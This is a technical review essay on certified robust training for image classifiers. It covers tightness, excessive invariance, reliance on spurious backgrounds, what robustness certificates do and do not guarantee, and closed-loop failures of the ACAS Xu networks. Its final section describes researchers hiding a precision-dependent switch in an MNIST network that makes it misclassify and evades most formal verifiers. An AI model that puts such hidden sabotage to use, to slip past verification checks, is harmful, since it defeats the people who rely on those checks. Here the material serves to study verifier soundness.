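Mao and colleagues also counted the neurons that are active on the unmodified image. With standard training, 42.99% were active. At ε = 0.1, the TAPS and MTL-IBP networks had fewer active neurons than the IBP network, but they were more accurate on unmodified images and had proofs for more images. This runs against researchers' earlier assumption that switching many neurons off was harmful. At ε = 0.3, the TAPS and MTL-IBP networks had more active neurons than the IBP network and were again more accurate on unmodified images. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods kept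 more neurons active at the larger radius. The number of active neurons is evidently a poor measure of how much useful information a network keeps.

### How much pressure is needed

Training methods that require less tightness do better at small radii, as the drawbacks of tightness would suggest. Across the CTBENCH networks trained at ε = 0.1 on MNIST and at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose steadily as tightness fell, and the best networks had a tightness close to 0. At the larger radii (0.3 and 8/255), all the networks were much tighter, and the relationship was unclear. Networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy.

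Kaulen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They compared each method across a range of settings instead of using one tuned network, and the lead of SABR and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 again nearly vanished at 8/255. They also showed that tuning on the test images, as CTBENCH and most earlier work did, inflates the reported accuracies. This probably affects the absolute figures more than the link with tightness.

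The contrast h₁ − h₂ shows how combined training can keep more of the object. If SABR's small box has a quarter of the full radius, the attack contributes 0.75ε and IBP contributes 3 × 0.25ε, so x₁ needs a class signal above 1.5ε instead of 3ε. At ε = 0.1, this lowers the threshold from 0.3 to 0.15, so training can keep a pixel with a signal of 0.2. MTL-IBP gives the same threshold if the IBP loss has a weight of a quarter, at least for the average margin. COLT's convex regions record how neurons vary together, so COLT would find the true radius for this contrast and the threshold would stay at ε.

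This matches the maps in which COLT keeps the digit and CROWN-IBP loses parts of it. It could also explain why the SABR network's MNIST map looked wrong, since SABR comes close to IBP's tightness at a large radius. However, the tightness of 0.950 comes from CIFAR-10, where the SABR network's map did show the object, so tightness alone doesn't predict which maps a person will recognise.

The training settings matter as well as the method. IBP training can mix in some of the standard loss, and Kaulen and colleagues got better results when they weighted that loss more heavily, and for longer, than earlier researchers had. In the single-layer example, a standard loss with a weight of 30% lowers the threshold for a pixel from ε to 0.7ε. Better settings raised CROWN-IBP's natural accuracy at 2/255 by nearly six points over the best published result. A map from one public CROWN-IBP network therefore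 can't show how much of the digit certified training has to discard.

### Excessive invariance

If a network has discarded strokes that people use to recognize a digit, someone should be able to turn it into a different digit by changing those strokes, without changing the network's answer. This failure is called *excessive invariance*. It is the opposite of the usual adversarial example, where the digit stays the same and the answer changes.

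Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, looked for such cases on MNIST. For each test digit, they searched rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training digits of other classes for a close match, then moved every pixel towards the match by at most 0.3. The procedure does not use a network. They showed the altered digits, mixed with unmodified ones, to 40 people. For 21 of 100 altered digits, the most common answer was a different class from the original. When at least 70% of the people had to agree, 14 had changed class and 74 had not.

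An adversarially trained network and a network with standard training both gave the old answer for all 21, so this result doesn't show that robust training made the problem worse. The evidence for that comes from another attack, which changed about 26 pixels per digit, with no limit on the size of each change, and altered the class of 55 digits in 100. On those 55, the standard network agreed with people 54% of the time. A network built to withstand changes to a few pixels agreed only 38% of the time, although a network trained with PGD within an L∞ ball did as well as the standard one, at 56%. With so few digits, only the larger differences mean much.

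None of these networks had certified training. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues tested one that did, a CROWN-IBP network trained on MNIST for a radius of 0.4. On digits that a program had altered within that radius, the network kept the old answer 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On digits that the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The network was stable, as it was trained to be, even on images where it should have changed its answer.

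The radius explains much of this. At 0.4, a white pixel can fall to 0.6 and a black one can rise to 0.4, leaving a fifth of the original contrast. At 0.5, every image can turn into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be robust on two different digits. Jacobsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. It withstands nearly all changes smaller than 0.5, but an image that a person reads as a 4 can become identical to a 1 after rounding.

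Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to *overly robust features* in standard datasets, which predict the class in the data but stay the same under changes large enough to alter the true class. The gap pixel in the table could be one. Its class signal is 0.40, so it would keep its weight at ε = 0.3, well after the faint stroke has lost its own. If a person's reading of the digit depends on that stroke, a network that uses only the gap pixel will miss a change to the stroke.

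Robust training isn't the only cause. Jacobsen and others, in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that they could change the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations. They blame the cross-entropy loss, which does little to make a network use other features once a few are enough to classify the training images. Robust training then affects which features the network uses, and the linear rule suggests that these are the strongest.

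It is still a conjecture that the missing strokes in the CROWN-IBP maps and the network whose answer stays the same when the digit changes are examples of the same phenomenon. Both involve the same training method and dataset, and both fit the selection rule. However, the network that Tramèr and colleagues tested was trained at a radius of 0.4, four times that of the central study's MNIST networks. Even at 0.3, the automatic attack changed which digit human readers saw in only about a fifth of cases, so at 0.1 it would probably do so in very few, and insensitivity within that radius would mostly be harmless. The maps also show how one hidden neuron responds to small changes, whereas the human studies test the network's final answer after large ones.

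Someone could test the connection between them by computing pixel maps for the network trained at 0.4 and comparing the maps with the pixels that the researchers altered by hand. If the discarded strokes are the cause, the altered pixels should lie mostly where the maps are blank. Restoring some of the standard loss during training should also then fill in the maps and bring the network's answers closer to people's.

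## Whether robust training reduces reliance on spurious correlations

Researchers have tested whether robust training makes a network less dependent on spurious correlations, such as the link between boats and water, and got conflicting results. The central study's pixel maps don't answer this question.

### The view from 2018 and 2019

Banerjee and colleagues started from the view that robust networks use features people recognise. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) provided much of the early evidence for this view. They computed how strongly each pixel affects the loss in standard and adversarially trained networks, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad animal classes. The pixels with the strongest effect followed edges and other things a person would notice in the adversarially trained networks, but looked like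 noise in the standard ones. Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments "only exploratory". The BlockMNIST results are another reason for caution, since a standard network's gradient can highlight places that carry no information about the class.

Their second experiment is more informative because it goes far outside the training radius. They trained networks on the animal photographs at a radius of 0.005, then let an attack change each pixel by up to 0.25. The altered images often looked like animals of another class when the attack targeted a robust network, and like noisy copies of the original when it targeted a standard one. So robust networks respond to visible characteristics of the animals, though they may also respond to the surroundings.

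*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines useful and robust features for images x with labels y of 1 or −1. A feature is any function f of the image. It is *useful* if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and *robust* if that average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image.

Two experiments on CIFAR-10 support the distinction. Both measure the size of an attack by L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In one, Ilyas and colleagues built a new training set from the features of a robust network. For each training image, they altered another randomly chosen image until the robust network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same output for both. A new network with only standard training on these images classified 85.40% of ordinary test images correctly, and 21.85%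 when the images were attacked within an L2 radius of 0.5. A network with standard training on the original images scored 95.25% and 0.0%.

The other experiment kept only the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues changed each image slightly to make a standard network assign it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. The new labels look wrong to a person. A network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. Standard networks therefore pick up patterns that people can't see but that predict the class.

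Researchers disagree about how to interpret these patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful features. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) extends the experiment to Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the type of bird. Networks trained on ordinary adversarial perturbations of these images focused heavily on the background, so some of the invisible patterns are probably traces of land and water.

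The definition of a robust feature doesn't require the feature to be part of the object. If most ships in a dataset have a large patch of blue behind them, the blue is a robust feature, because it helps predict the label and no small change to the pixels removes it.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, looked for the reason why robust networks have clearer gradient maps. They defined the *alignment* of an image x with its gradient g as

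|x · g| / ‖g‖,

where ‖g‖ is the gradient's L2 length. For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, this is exactly the L2 distance from the image to the nearest point where the answer changes. The most robust classifier of this type is therefore the one whose gradient looks most like the image.

To test this on neural networks, they trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned an ImageNet network at several settings, penalizing large gradients instead of using adversarial training. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both datasets, although it levelled off on MNIST. Across individual images, alignment and robustness were closely correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet.

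Alignment compares the gradient with the whole image, including the background. Suppose an image has one object pixel and one background pixel, both with the value 1. The alignment is 1 whether the gradient is 1 on the object and 0 on the background or the reverse. On MNIST, blank pixels have the value 0 and add nothing to x · g, so a gradient there lowers the alignment only by increasing ‖g‖. The result may explain why robust maps look like pictures, but it doesn't show that they highlight the object.

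By 2020, some researchers had extended the view to spurious correlations. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) says that one benefit of robustness is that a network can avoid "shortcut features", which are logically irrelevant but may be strongly correlated with the class. They reason that adversarial noise obscures such features. They also recognise that if an attacker can change only m pixels, training against the attack helps only with shortcuts that fit into m pixels. This may rule out backgrounds, which usually fill most of the picture.

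### When the background is the strong feature

A theoretical example from Tsipras and colleagues shows how the argument can fail. One feature is always 1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Many other features are each weakly linked to the label, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained in the standard way relies on the average. An attacker who can shift every feature slightly can reverse all the weak ones, which leaves this classifier right less than 1% of the time. Adversarial training gives all the weight to the strong feature, and the resulting classifier is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

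The mathematics does not depend on what the features depict. Suppose the strong feature is the background, land or water, and the weak ones are details of the bird. The standard classifier then correctly classifies more than 99% of birds on the wrong background, while the adversarially trained classifier gets all of them wrong.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) studied the general problem in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. In their model, a linear predictor estimates a number from *core* features, which determine the number up to some noise, and *spurious* features, which are only correlated with the core ones. With unlimited data and no attacker, the best predictor gives the spurious features no weight.

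An attacker changes this. Let σ be the predictor's typical error on unmodified data. Moayeri and colleagues show that the average worst-case squared error is about

0.36σ² + (0.80σ + εN)²,

where N measures the size of the weights and depends on the type of attack:

- For an L∞ attack, N is the sum of the absolute weights.
- For an L2 attack, N is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
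- For an L1 attack, where all the changes together may add up to at most ε, N is the largest single absolute weight.

A spurious feature can reduce N while increasing σ only a little. The table compares three sets of weights for a case with one core feature and one spurious feature that nearly copies it. All three sets give almost the same prediction, and the last three columns show how far an attacker can move that prediction.

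| Weights (core, spurious) | L∞ attack | L2 attack | L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | ε | ε | ε |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | ε | 0.71ε | 0.50ε |
| 0 and 1/3, with the spurious feature on three times the scale | 0.33ε | 0.33ε | 0.33ε |

Training against L1 or L2 attacks puts some weight on the spurious feature, because splitting the weight between the two features forces the attacker to divide a limited perturbation between them. Splitting gains nothing against an L∞ attack, which can change both features by the full ε. If the spurious feature has the larger scale, though, a change of ε is smaller relative to it, so training against any of the three attacks puts more weight on it than on the other feature.

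Moayeri and colleagues computed the best weights for a model with two core and three spurious features. With L1 and L2 attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose with the attack size ε. With L∞ attacks, the spurious features received weight only after they scaled those features up.

The distinction matters because all the certified training methods in CTBENCH, and the proofs in the central study, use the L∞ ball. The model gives reason to expect L∞ training to increase reliance on the background when backgrounds differ strongly between classes, but not in general.

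### Twenty networks on five benchmarks

Moayeri and colleagues then compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with standard networks of the same architectures. Half were ResNet18s and half were ResNet50s, and each architecture was trained at five L2 and five L∞ radii.

| Benchmark | Test | L2 networks | L∞ networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | objects on backgrounds from random classes instead of their own | larger drop than standard in 9 of 10 | larger drop in 5 of 10 |
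| Waterbirds | birds on the wrong background instead of the right one | larger drop in 10 of 10 | larger drop in 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10 | noise on the object compared with noise on the background | relatively less sensitive to the object | relatively less sensitive to the object |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | noise on core regions compared with noise elsewhere | relatively less sensitive to core regions | no such decrease |
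| ObjectNet | household objects in unusual places and positions | accuracy falls more than ImageNet accuracy does | accuracy falls more than ImageNet accuracy does |

The L2 results are convincing. The largest reported effect on ImageNet-9 was in the ResNet50 trained with the largest L2 radius, which lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds came from random classes, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet50.

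For L∞ training, the evidence is much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says that adversarially trained classifiers rely on backgrounds more than standard ones do, but the L∞ counts of 5 of 10 and 6 of 10 are about what chance would produce. There is some reason to take the L∞ results more seriously than the counts alone would justify, because the drops grew almost steadily with the radius, so the larger drops tend to come from the networks with the strongest robust training. The counts also use absolute drops in accuracy, and a robust network has less accuracy to lose. The ResNet50 with the largest L∞ radius classified 54.53% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.80% for the standard one. But when Moayeri and colleagues repeated the tests on a wider architecture, L∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on the background in some cases, which they write that their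 theory doesn't explain.

ObjectNet changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects as well as their surroundings, so a drop in accuracy there may not come from the background. For Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues kept each ImageNet network fixed and trained only a new final layer on the birds, without attacks. Their test therefore shows which features robust training left available to the final layer, but not which features robust training on Waterbirds itself would select.

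Moayeri and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether a spurious correlation can make a network more robust. They tinted the CIFAR-10 images, usually red for five of the classes and green for the other five. They trained networks on these images in the standard way, then attacked them on test images with the same link between tint and class. The stronger the link, the higher the accuracy under attack. The benefit was up to four times as large as on unmodified images. Relying on a spurious correlation can therefore raise a network's accuracy under attack, provided the test images contain the correlation too.

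### When L∞ perturbations help

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, examined why the L∞ results vary. Their data model has one core feature, which always matches the class, and one spurious feature, which matches it with probability ζ. The values of each feature form two clusters, centred at μ and −μ. A feature's *separability* measures how far apart its clusters are compared with the noise within them. If the feature is a single number with noise variance 1, its separability is μ².

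Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes after every update. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced it with a procedure in two stages:

1. Train a linear classifier on unmodified data.
2. Use it to shift every training example by ε in the direction that most reduces its margin.
3. Train a second classifier on the shifted data.
4. Compare the two classifiers on test data in which the spurious feature matches the class only half the time.

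In this model, L∞ perturbations can reduce reliance on the spurious feature in two cases. When the correlation is moderate, they help over a wide range of separabilities. When the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one, they can help even if the correlation is very strong. If the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is easier to separate, both L∞ and L2 perturbations can increase reliance on it. L2 perturbations showed no consistent benefit under any condition.

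The selection rule for single-layer classifiers helps explain these conditions. It shrinks every class signal by ε. A spurious feature centred at μ that matches the class with probability ζ has an average class signal of (2ζ − 1)μ. The rule gives the following results for three invented cases with equal noise.

| Core centre | Spurious centre | ζ | Spurious signal | Spurious share of weight, ε = 0 | Spurious share of weight, ε = 0.3 |
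|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 0.4 | 29% | 13% |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 0.9 | 31% | 26% |
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 1.8 | 64% | 68% |

Subtracting the same ε from both signals removes a larger share of the weaker one. L∞ training therefore reduces the spurious signal's influence if that signal is weaker than the core signal, and increases it if it is stronger. The calculation is rough because it treats matching and mismatched examples as a single cluster, so only the direction of each change is informative. Moayeri and colleagues' model also predicts that L∞ training will favour the background in the third case.

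Wang and colleagues checked their results on synthetic data with two features. Ordinary adversarial training, with a new attack at every step, gave the same pattern as the two-stage procedure. They haven't tested the conditions on images, and they note that separability is hard to measure in real data. Their theoretical maps also use a very small radius, ε = 0.01. The conditions are plausible, but nobody can yet tell which case applies to a real dataset.

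### Corruption tests of certified networks

None of the networks in these experiments had certified training. The closest evidence on certified networks comes from Mao and colleagues, who tested the CTBENCH networks on MNIST-C, a set of MNIST digits with 15 kinds of corruption that the networks had not seen in training. For each network, they divided accuracy on the corrupted digits by accuracy on ordinary ones.

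Certified training improved this ratio over standard training for most corruptions. It helped more than adversarial training on a corruption that applies an edge detector to the digit, while adversarial training did better on one that adds a stripe. Both failed on changes in brightness. Certified training tended to help a lot or do considerable harm, depending on the corruption, and it usually did harm where adversarial training had no advantage over standard training. The networks with the highest certified accuracy were not reliably the best on corrupted digits, and the training radius made little difference in most cases. Mao and colleagues report consistent results on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10.

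Accuracy on MNIST-C is useful evidence about how a network handles unfamiliar images, but it is little evidence about whether the network relies on spurious correlations. A corruption such as blur affects images of every class in the same way, so it preserves correlations such as the one between boats and water. Moayeri and colleagues therefore used ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet, as a control. All their networks kept roughly the same proportion of their ordinary accuracy on it, and the adversarially trained ones fell behind only on ObjectNet. A network could therefore do well on MNIST-C and still depend on a background that predicts the class.

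The failure on brightness is relevant to MNIST's blank background because brightening a digit turns its black surroundings grey, a change that can be much larger than the training radius. A network whose proof feature hardly responds to background changes within that radius may still misclassify the digit when the whole background changes. But brightening also affects the strokes, so the result doesn't show which part of the image causes the errors.

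A limited search found no test of certifiably trained networks on Waterbirds or a similar benchmark for reliance on image backgrounds. This may be partly because these benchmarks use larger photographs, while certified training has mostly used images of 64 × 64 pixels or smaller.

### Blank backgrounds and predictive backgrounds

Most of the conflict arises because "spurious" can describe either an uninformative background pixel or a background that predicts the class, and robust training treats the two very differently.

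Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s on MNIST. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation with the class. Some of these correlations can arise by chance, because in a finite sample even an unrelated pixel is slightly brighter in one class than in the other. With 10,000 training images, the chance correlation of such a pixel is typically 0.01 or less. The classifier trained against L∞ attacks at ε = 0.2 gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the class was below a threshold set by ε, and its absolute weights added up to 13.69, compared with 41.08 for the standard classifier. The accuracies reported for the robust classifier contain an error, since it appears to do better on test images under attack than on unmodified ones. Background pixels of this kind lose their weight at almost any useful radius, which fits the central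 study's maps of MNIST digits.

The difference between forest and open water covers most of the image and far exceeds the usual perturbation radii for photographs, so an L∞ attack can't remove it. But robust training may reduce the weight on details that distinguish the birds, such as beak shape, if they are faint or cover few pixels. The background's share of the total weight can then rise even though its own weight falls.

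This makes the central study's CIFAR-10 maps harder to interpret than its MNIST maps. CIFAR-10 contains ships and aeroplanes, whose surroundings partly predict the class, and sea or sky can easily differ from grass by more than 8/255. The selection rule doesn't explain why a robust network would discard such a cue, yet the COLT and CROWN-IBP maps show little background. The cue may depend on a neuron other than the top one, or the network may respond only to large changes in it, which the maps can't show. A network may also have dropped the cue for some other reason. Swapping the backgrounds of CIFAR-10 images would distinguish these explanations better than another set of maps would.

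*Corner Cases* (2025) cites work that ranked ImageNet images by their spurious cues and found that reliance on such cues depends more on the training data than on the training method. If that also holds for certified training, two networks trained with the same method and certified at the same radius could differ greatly in how much they rely on spurious correlations.

The tinted CIFAR-10 images could be used to test certified training with little compute. Moayeri and colleagues raised one colour channel by 0.25, and in the strongest version the tint matched the class 95% of the time. This gives each red or green value a class signal of about 0.11, well above the radius of 8/255 (about 0.03). A network can detect the tint by adding up the red values and subtracting the green ones. Nothing has to cancel in that sum, so IBP bounds it exactly. Recognising an object's shape takes contrasts between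 overlapping groups of pixels, and IBP overestimates how far an attacker can change those. Certified training might therefore favour the tint even more than adversarial training does. To find out, someone could train one network with IBP and one with PGD on the tinted images, then swap the colours in the test set and compare their losses in accuracy.

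## What a certificate is evidence of

According to the argument that features don't matter, if certified training produced a network that relied on the tint and ignored the object, its certificates would be just as valid as those of a network that relied on the object. A sound proof covers every image in the ball, even if the proof rests on the tint.

### Whether the reasons count

The argument is right about an attacker who starts from a certified image and can change each pixel by at most ε. (If ε is large, such a change can turn one digit into another, so the classifier's answer should change. The fault is then in the property, not the proof.) It is also right when the property covers every input the system will ever receive. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard on formal methods, calls such properties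 *global*. Its example is air traffic collision avoidance, where inputs such as distance and speed have a meaning, so engineers can write down the valid range of each. They can't specify valid images this way, because a range for each pixel doesn't separate photographs from noise. Robustness certificates for image classifiers are therefore *local*, and the standard lists their failure to extend to other images as a drawback.

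People usually want assurance about inputs outside the certified balls. A hospital that installs a certified classifier cares about the next patient's scan, which is in none of them. Whether the certificates help depends on where that scan comes from.

If a new image comes from the same source as the test images, the test results are enough to estimate the chance that it will have a proof. The CROWN-IBP network in the central study had proofs for 482 of 500 MNIST images at ε = 0.02. If those images are a fair sample, the next digit from the same source has about a 96% chance of having a proof, give or take two points, whatever features the proofs rest on. A hospital could also run the verifier on a new scan, but without the correct diagnosis it could prove only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is right.

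If the scan comes from a different machine and has a different background, the old sample no longer represents it. The network should still work if it relies on the object but may fail if it relies on the background, so it matters which features it uses. The certificates hardly help distinguish these cases, because the standard network had proofs for 459 of the same 500 images. A certificate for one image should shift even odds between the CROWN-IBP network and the standard one to about 51 to 49. A certificate at ε = 0.1 would favour robust training much more strongly, but a robustly trained network can still depend on a background that predicts the class.

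Inspecting features helps with the new machine only if the inspection measures something that carries over to it. The pixel maps measure sensitivity to changes of at most ε, so they are indirect evidence at best. Banerjee and colleagues suggest using the maps to choose among networks with similar robustness, which seems reasonable because the certificates can't distinguish those networks. They also make a much stronger claim, that the proofs of trustworthy networks should capture "human-aligned internal representations". To support it, they would need evidence that networks with clean maps fail less often under new conditions, and their study has none.

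### Proofs are not functions

How a network behaves on a new scan depends only on the function it computes, but its proof features also depend on its architecture. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that two networks with identical outputs can have different proof features. Those two networks would make the same mistakes in every hospital, so comparing their proof features can't show which will fail.

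The same problem can arise within a single network. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose proofs that use a smaller *abstract network*. Their method replaces some neurons with the interval of values those neurons can contribute. One part of the proof shows that the abstract network allows for everything the original can do, and the other shows that the property holds for the abstract network.

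Abstraction can remove a neuron from the proof features without changing the margin's lower bound. Suppose the margin is h₁ + h₂ − 1.5, where neuron h₁ responds to a stroke and lies in [0.9, 1.1], and neuron h₂ responds to blank background and lies in [0.9, 1]. The lower bound is 0.3. It turns negative if ProFIt prunes either neuron, so the sufficient set contains both. An abstraction could instead remove h₂ and add the interval [0.9, 1] to the constant. The bound would still be 0.3, but h₁ would be the only proof feature left to rank and map. The background would then affect the proof only through the calculation that put h₂ in [0.9, 1].

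The main evidence against this objection is that different verifiers nearly always rank the same feature first. But those verifiers all keep every neuron, so one that uses an abstraction like the one above could rank a different feature first. The comparison also keeps the network fixed, while the objection is about changing the network.

Still, the objection shows only that proof features don't *determine* behaviour. Nobody has to choose between two networks with identical outputs. People choose between networks that training has actually produced, and among those, a proof feature that responds to the background might well go along with failures on new backgrounds. Someone could test this by training a few dozen networks, measuring how much of each top map lies on the background, and checking whether that share predicts the loss of accuracy when the backgrounds change. (A property about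 pixels instead of hidden neurons would avoid the objection altogether, because two networks with identical outputs either both have it or both lack it.)

#### The comparison with program proofs

The readable statements that Banerjee and colleagues point to in program proofs are often *invariants*, which stay true on every pass through a loop. For example, a program can divide a by b through repeated subtraction, starting with r set to a and q set to 0. While r is at least b, it subtracts b from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is a = q·b + r. When the loop ends, r is smaller than b, so q is the quotient and r is the remainder. A person who reads the invariant understands why the program works.

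Like proof features, a program's invariants aren't properties of the function it computes. A program that uses long division has different invariants from one that computes the same quotient another way. If that objection were enough to dismiss proof features, it would also be enough to dismiss proofs that use invariants, which people find very useful.

Invariants have two advantages over proof features. The equation a = q·b + r holds for all whole numbers a and b with b above 0, whereas a proof feature holds only inside one ball. The programmer also gave the variables their meaning; r, for example, is what remains to be divided. "Neuron 17 lies between 0.9 and 1.1" is proved just as rigorously, but it is uninformative until somebody interprets neuron 17, which the proof doesn't do.

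The comparison also relies on a favourable example. Automatic solvers produce proofs about programs too, and these can be very large and meant for another program to check, so a person would learn little from reading one.

### Real images outside every ball

In 2019, *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* already described verifying balls around test images as a compromise. The ideal would be to verify all "reasonable" inputs, but that set is hard to define.

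In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) computed the L∞ distance between every two MNIST images of the same digit. Even the closest pair in each class was clearly farther apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. They report that certified balls around the training images would cover 0% of the test images.

This result partly reflects how strict L∞ distance is. An image is outside the ball if even one pixel differs by more than the radius, so shifting a digit sideways by a single pixel usually moves it outside. The balls still cover small perturbations, but they contain practically no other handwriting.

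Geng and colleagues therefore tried to certify regions of a different shape, which they define by the network's own neurons:

1. Run all training images of one digit through the network and count how often each neuron is active.
2. Choose a threshold δ, for example 0.99.
3. List the neurons that are active for at least 99% of the images, and those that are inactive for at least 99%. Together they form the digit's *activation pattern*.
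4. Ask a verifier to prove that every input with this pattern gets that digit as its answer, however far it is from any training image.

A lower δ puts more neurons into the pattern, so fewer images match it. The last column below gives the total number of matching images across all ten digits.

| δ | Images of a 1 that match the pattern for 1 (of 1,135) | Images of other digits that match it | Images that match their own digit's pattern (of 10,000) |
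|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 | 9,749 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 | 7,815 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 | 2,924 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 | 778 |

The verifier Marabou completed the proof over the entire input space for the digit 1 at δ = 0.99, the only digit for which the paper reports such a proof. The certificate covers 84% of the test images of a 1, up from 0%. The 84% applies only to this digit, although the abstract gives it as the figure for MNIST. Across all ten digits, 78% of the images match their patterns. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) uses the same approach and also criticises balls as too restrictive for unseen data.

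The features a network uses matter more when the certified region is larger. The pattern consists of neurons in the network, so it reflects whatever the network has learned. If a network detects ships by their blue surroundings, the pattern for ships will include the neurons that detect blue, and a verifier may well prove that the network classifies every input with this pattern as a ship. The certificate would then cover many unseen photographs, including pictures of blue water with no ship.

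Inspecting features could help more with this gap between a certificate and what people want from it than with any other. If we knew that the pattern depends on blue, we would know which new photographs to worry about. The inspection would have to cover large changes to the background as well as small ones.

### A sound controller in an unsafe loop

A network that controls a machine affects its own future inputs, and a proof about a single run of the network doesn't account for this. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined a well-known case, ACAS Xu, which is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design used a huge table of advice, and a later prototype compressed the table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small neural networks. Every second, one of these networks receives the distance, angles and speeds of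 two aircraft and advises the pilot or autopilot to do nothing or to make a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Researchers often test verifiers on these networks, mostly with *open-loop* properties, which concern a single run of the network. One such property requires the network to command a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A network can satisfy this property and still fail to prevent a collision, because safety also depends on how the aircraft responds and on the advice the network gives in the following seconds.

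Bak and Tran checked the whole loop by working backwards from near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft at the same altitude come within 500 feet of each other. They divided all such collisions into 1,267,200 groups and computed, second by second, which earlier situations could have led to each group. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings before running the networks, which left a finite number of cases. A group was unsafe if they could trace it back to a flight that began outside the system's range of 60,760 feet.

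The program usually took less than a minute to find a flight in which the aircraft came too close. They still came too close when the flights were replayed with the original networks and without rounding. The flights assumed ideal conditions, with perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every command and an intruder that flew in a straight line.

In one flight, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range. This is the kind of response the open-loop property requires, but the aircraft is too slow to escape. In another, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turns it back.

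Random testing is a poor substitute for this search. Batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters averaged about 17 near-collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 when the altitude difference was changing. Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe when the aircraft carrying it flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which required checking 3.7 million cases. That proof applies to the real system only if the real system rounds its inputs the same way.

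Inspecting the networks' features would probably not have revealed the first failure, because commanding a turn was sensible and the aircraft ran out of time. In another failure, the system switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180° to 180°, two values that describe the same direction. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump is the cause, and inspecting how the advice depends on the angle might have revealed it.

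### Proofs about arithmetic that the computer doesn't do

The earlier soundness failures came from rounding inside the verifier. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes a different problem, which remains even if the verifier makes no numerical errors. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if it correctly bounds the network defined by exact arithmetic. It is *practically sound* if it bounds every output the deployed program can produce.

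The two differ because computers store numbers with limited precision. In the usual 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, so a computer working from left to right gets 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ but 1 for 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. The order in which a computer adds a neuron's inputs depends on the processor, the software and the number of images it handles at once.

Szász and colleagues hid a switch in an MNIST network trained to be robust within a radius of 0.1. The switch is an added neuron whose output depends on the order or precision of the addition. Depending on that output, the network either works as before or gives wrong answers. On the same graphics processor and software, one version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11% one at a time.

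They then ran ten combinations of verifier and computing environment on 100 images. All ten detected the danger in that version, but six missed it in a harder one. All ten missed it in two other versions. One of these depends on the numerical precision. Very few orders of addition trigger the other, and none of the eight environments in their experiments did. DeepZ, the verifier behind the 2023 version of the central study, was among those that missed both.

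These networks were deliberately sabotaged, so they represent the worst case. In an ordinary network, changing the order of addition normally changes the scores only slightly, which matters mainly when the proven margin is close to zero. The central study accepts a margin of exactly zero, which leaves no room for even these small changes. Szász and colleagues offer no practically sound verifier, but they explain what one would need. If the deployed system always adds in the same order, the verifier can compute its bounds in that order, with the same precision and rounding.

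Pixel maps would not expose the switch, because its output doesn't depend on the image and its own map would be blank. Someone who looked through the weights might notice the enormous numbers. Checking the proof with an independent program wouldn't help either. Elboher and colleagues want such checks because verifiers can have bugs, but a check would only confirm that the proof is correct for exact arithmetic.

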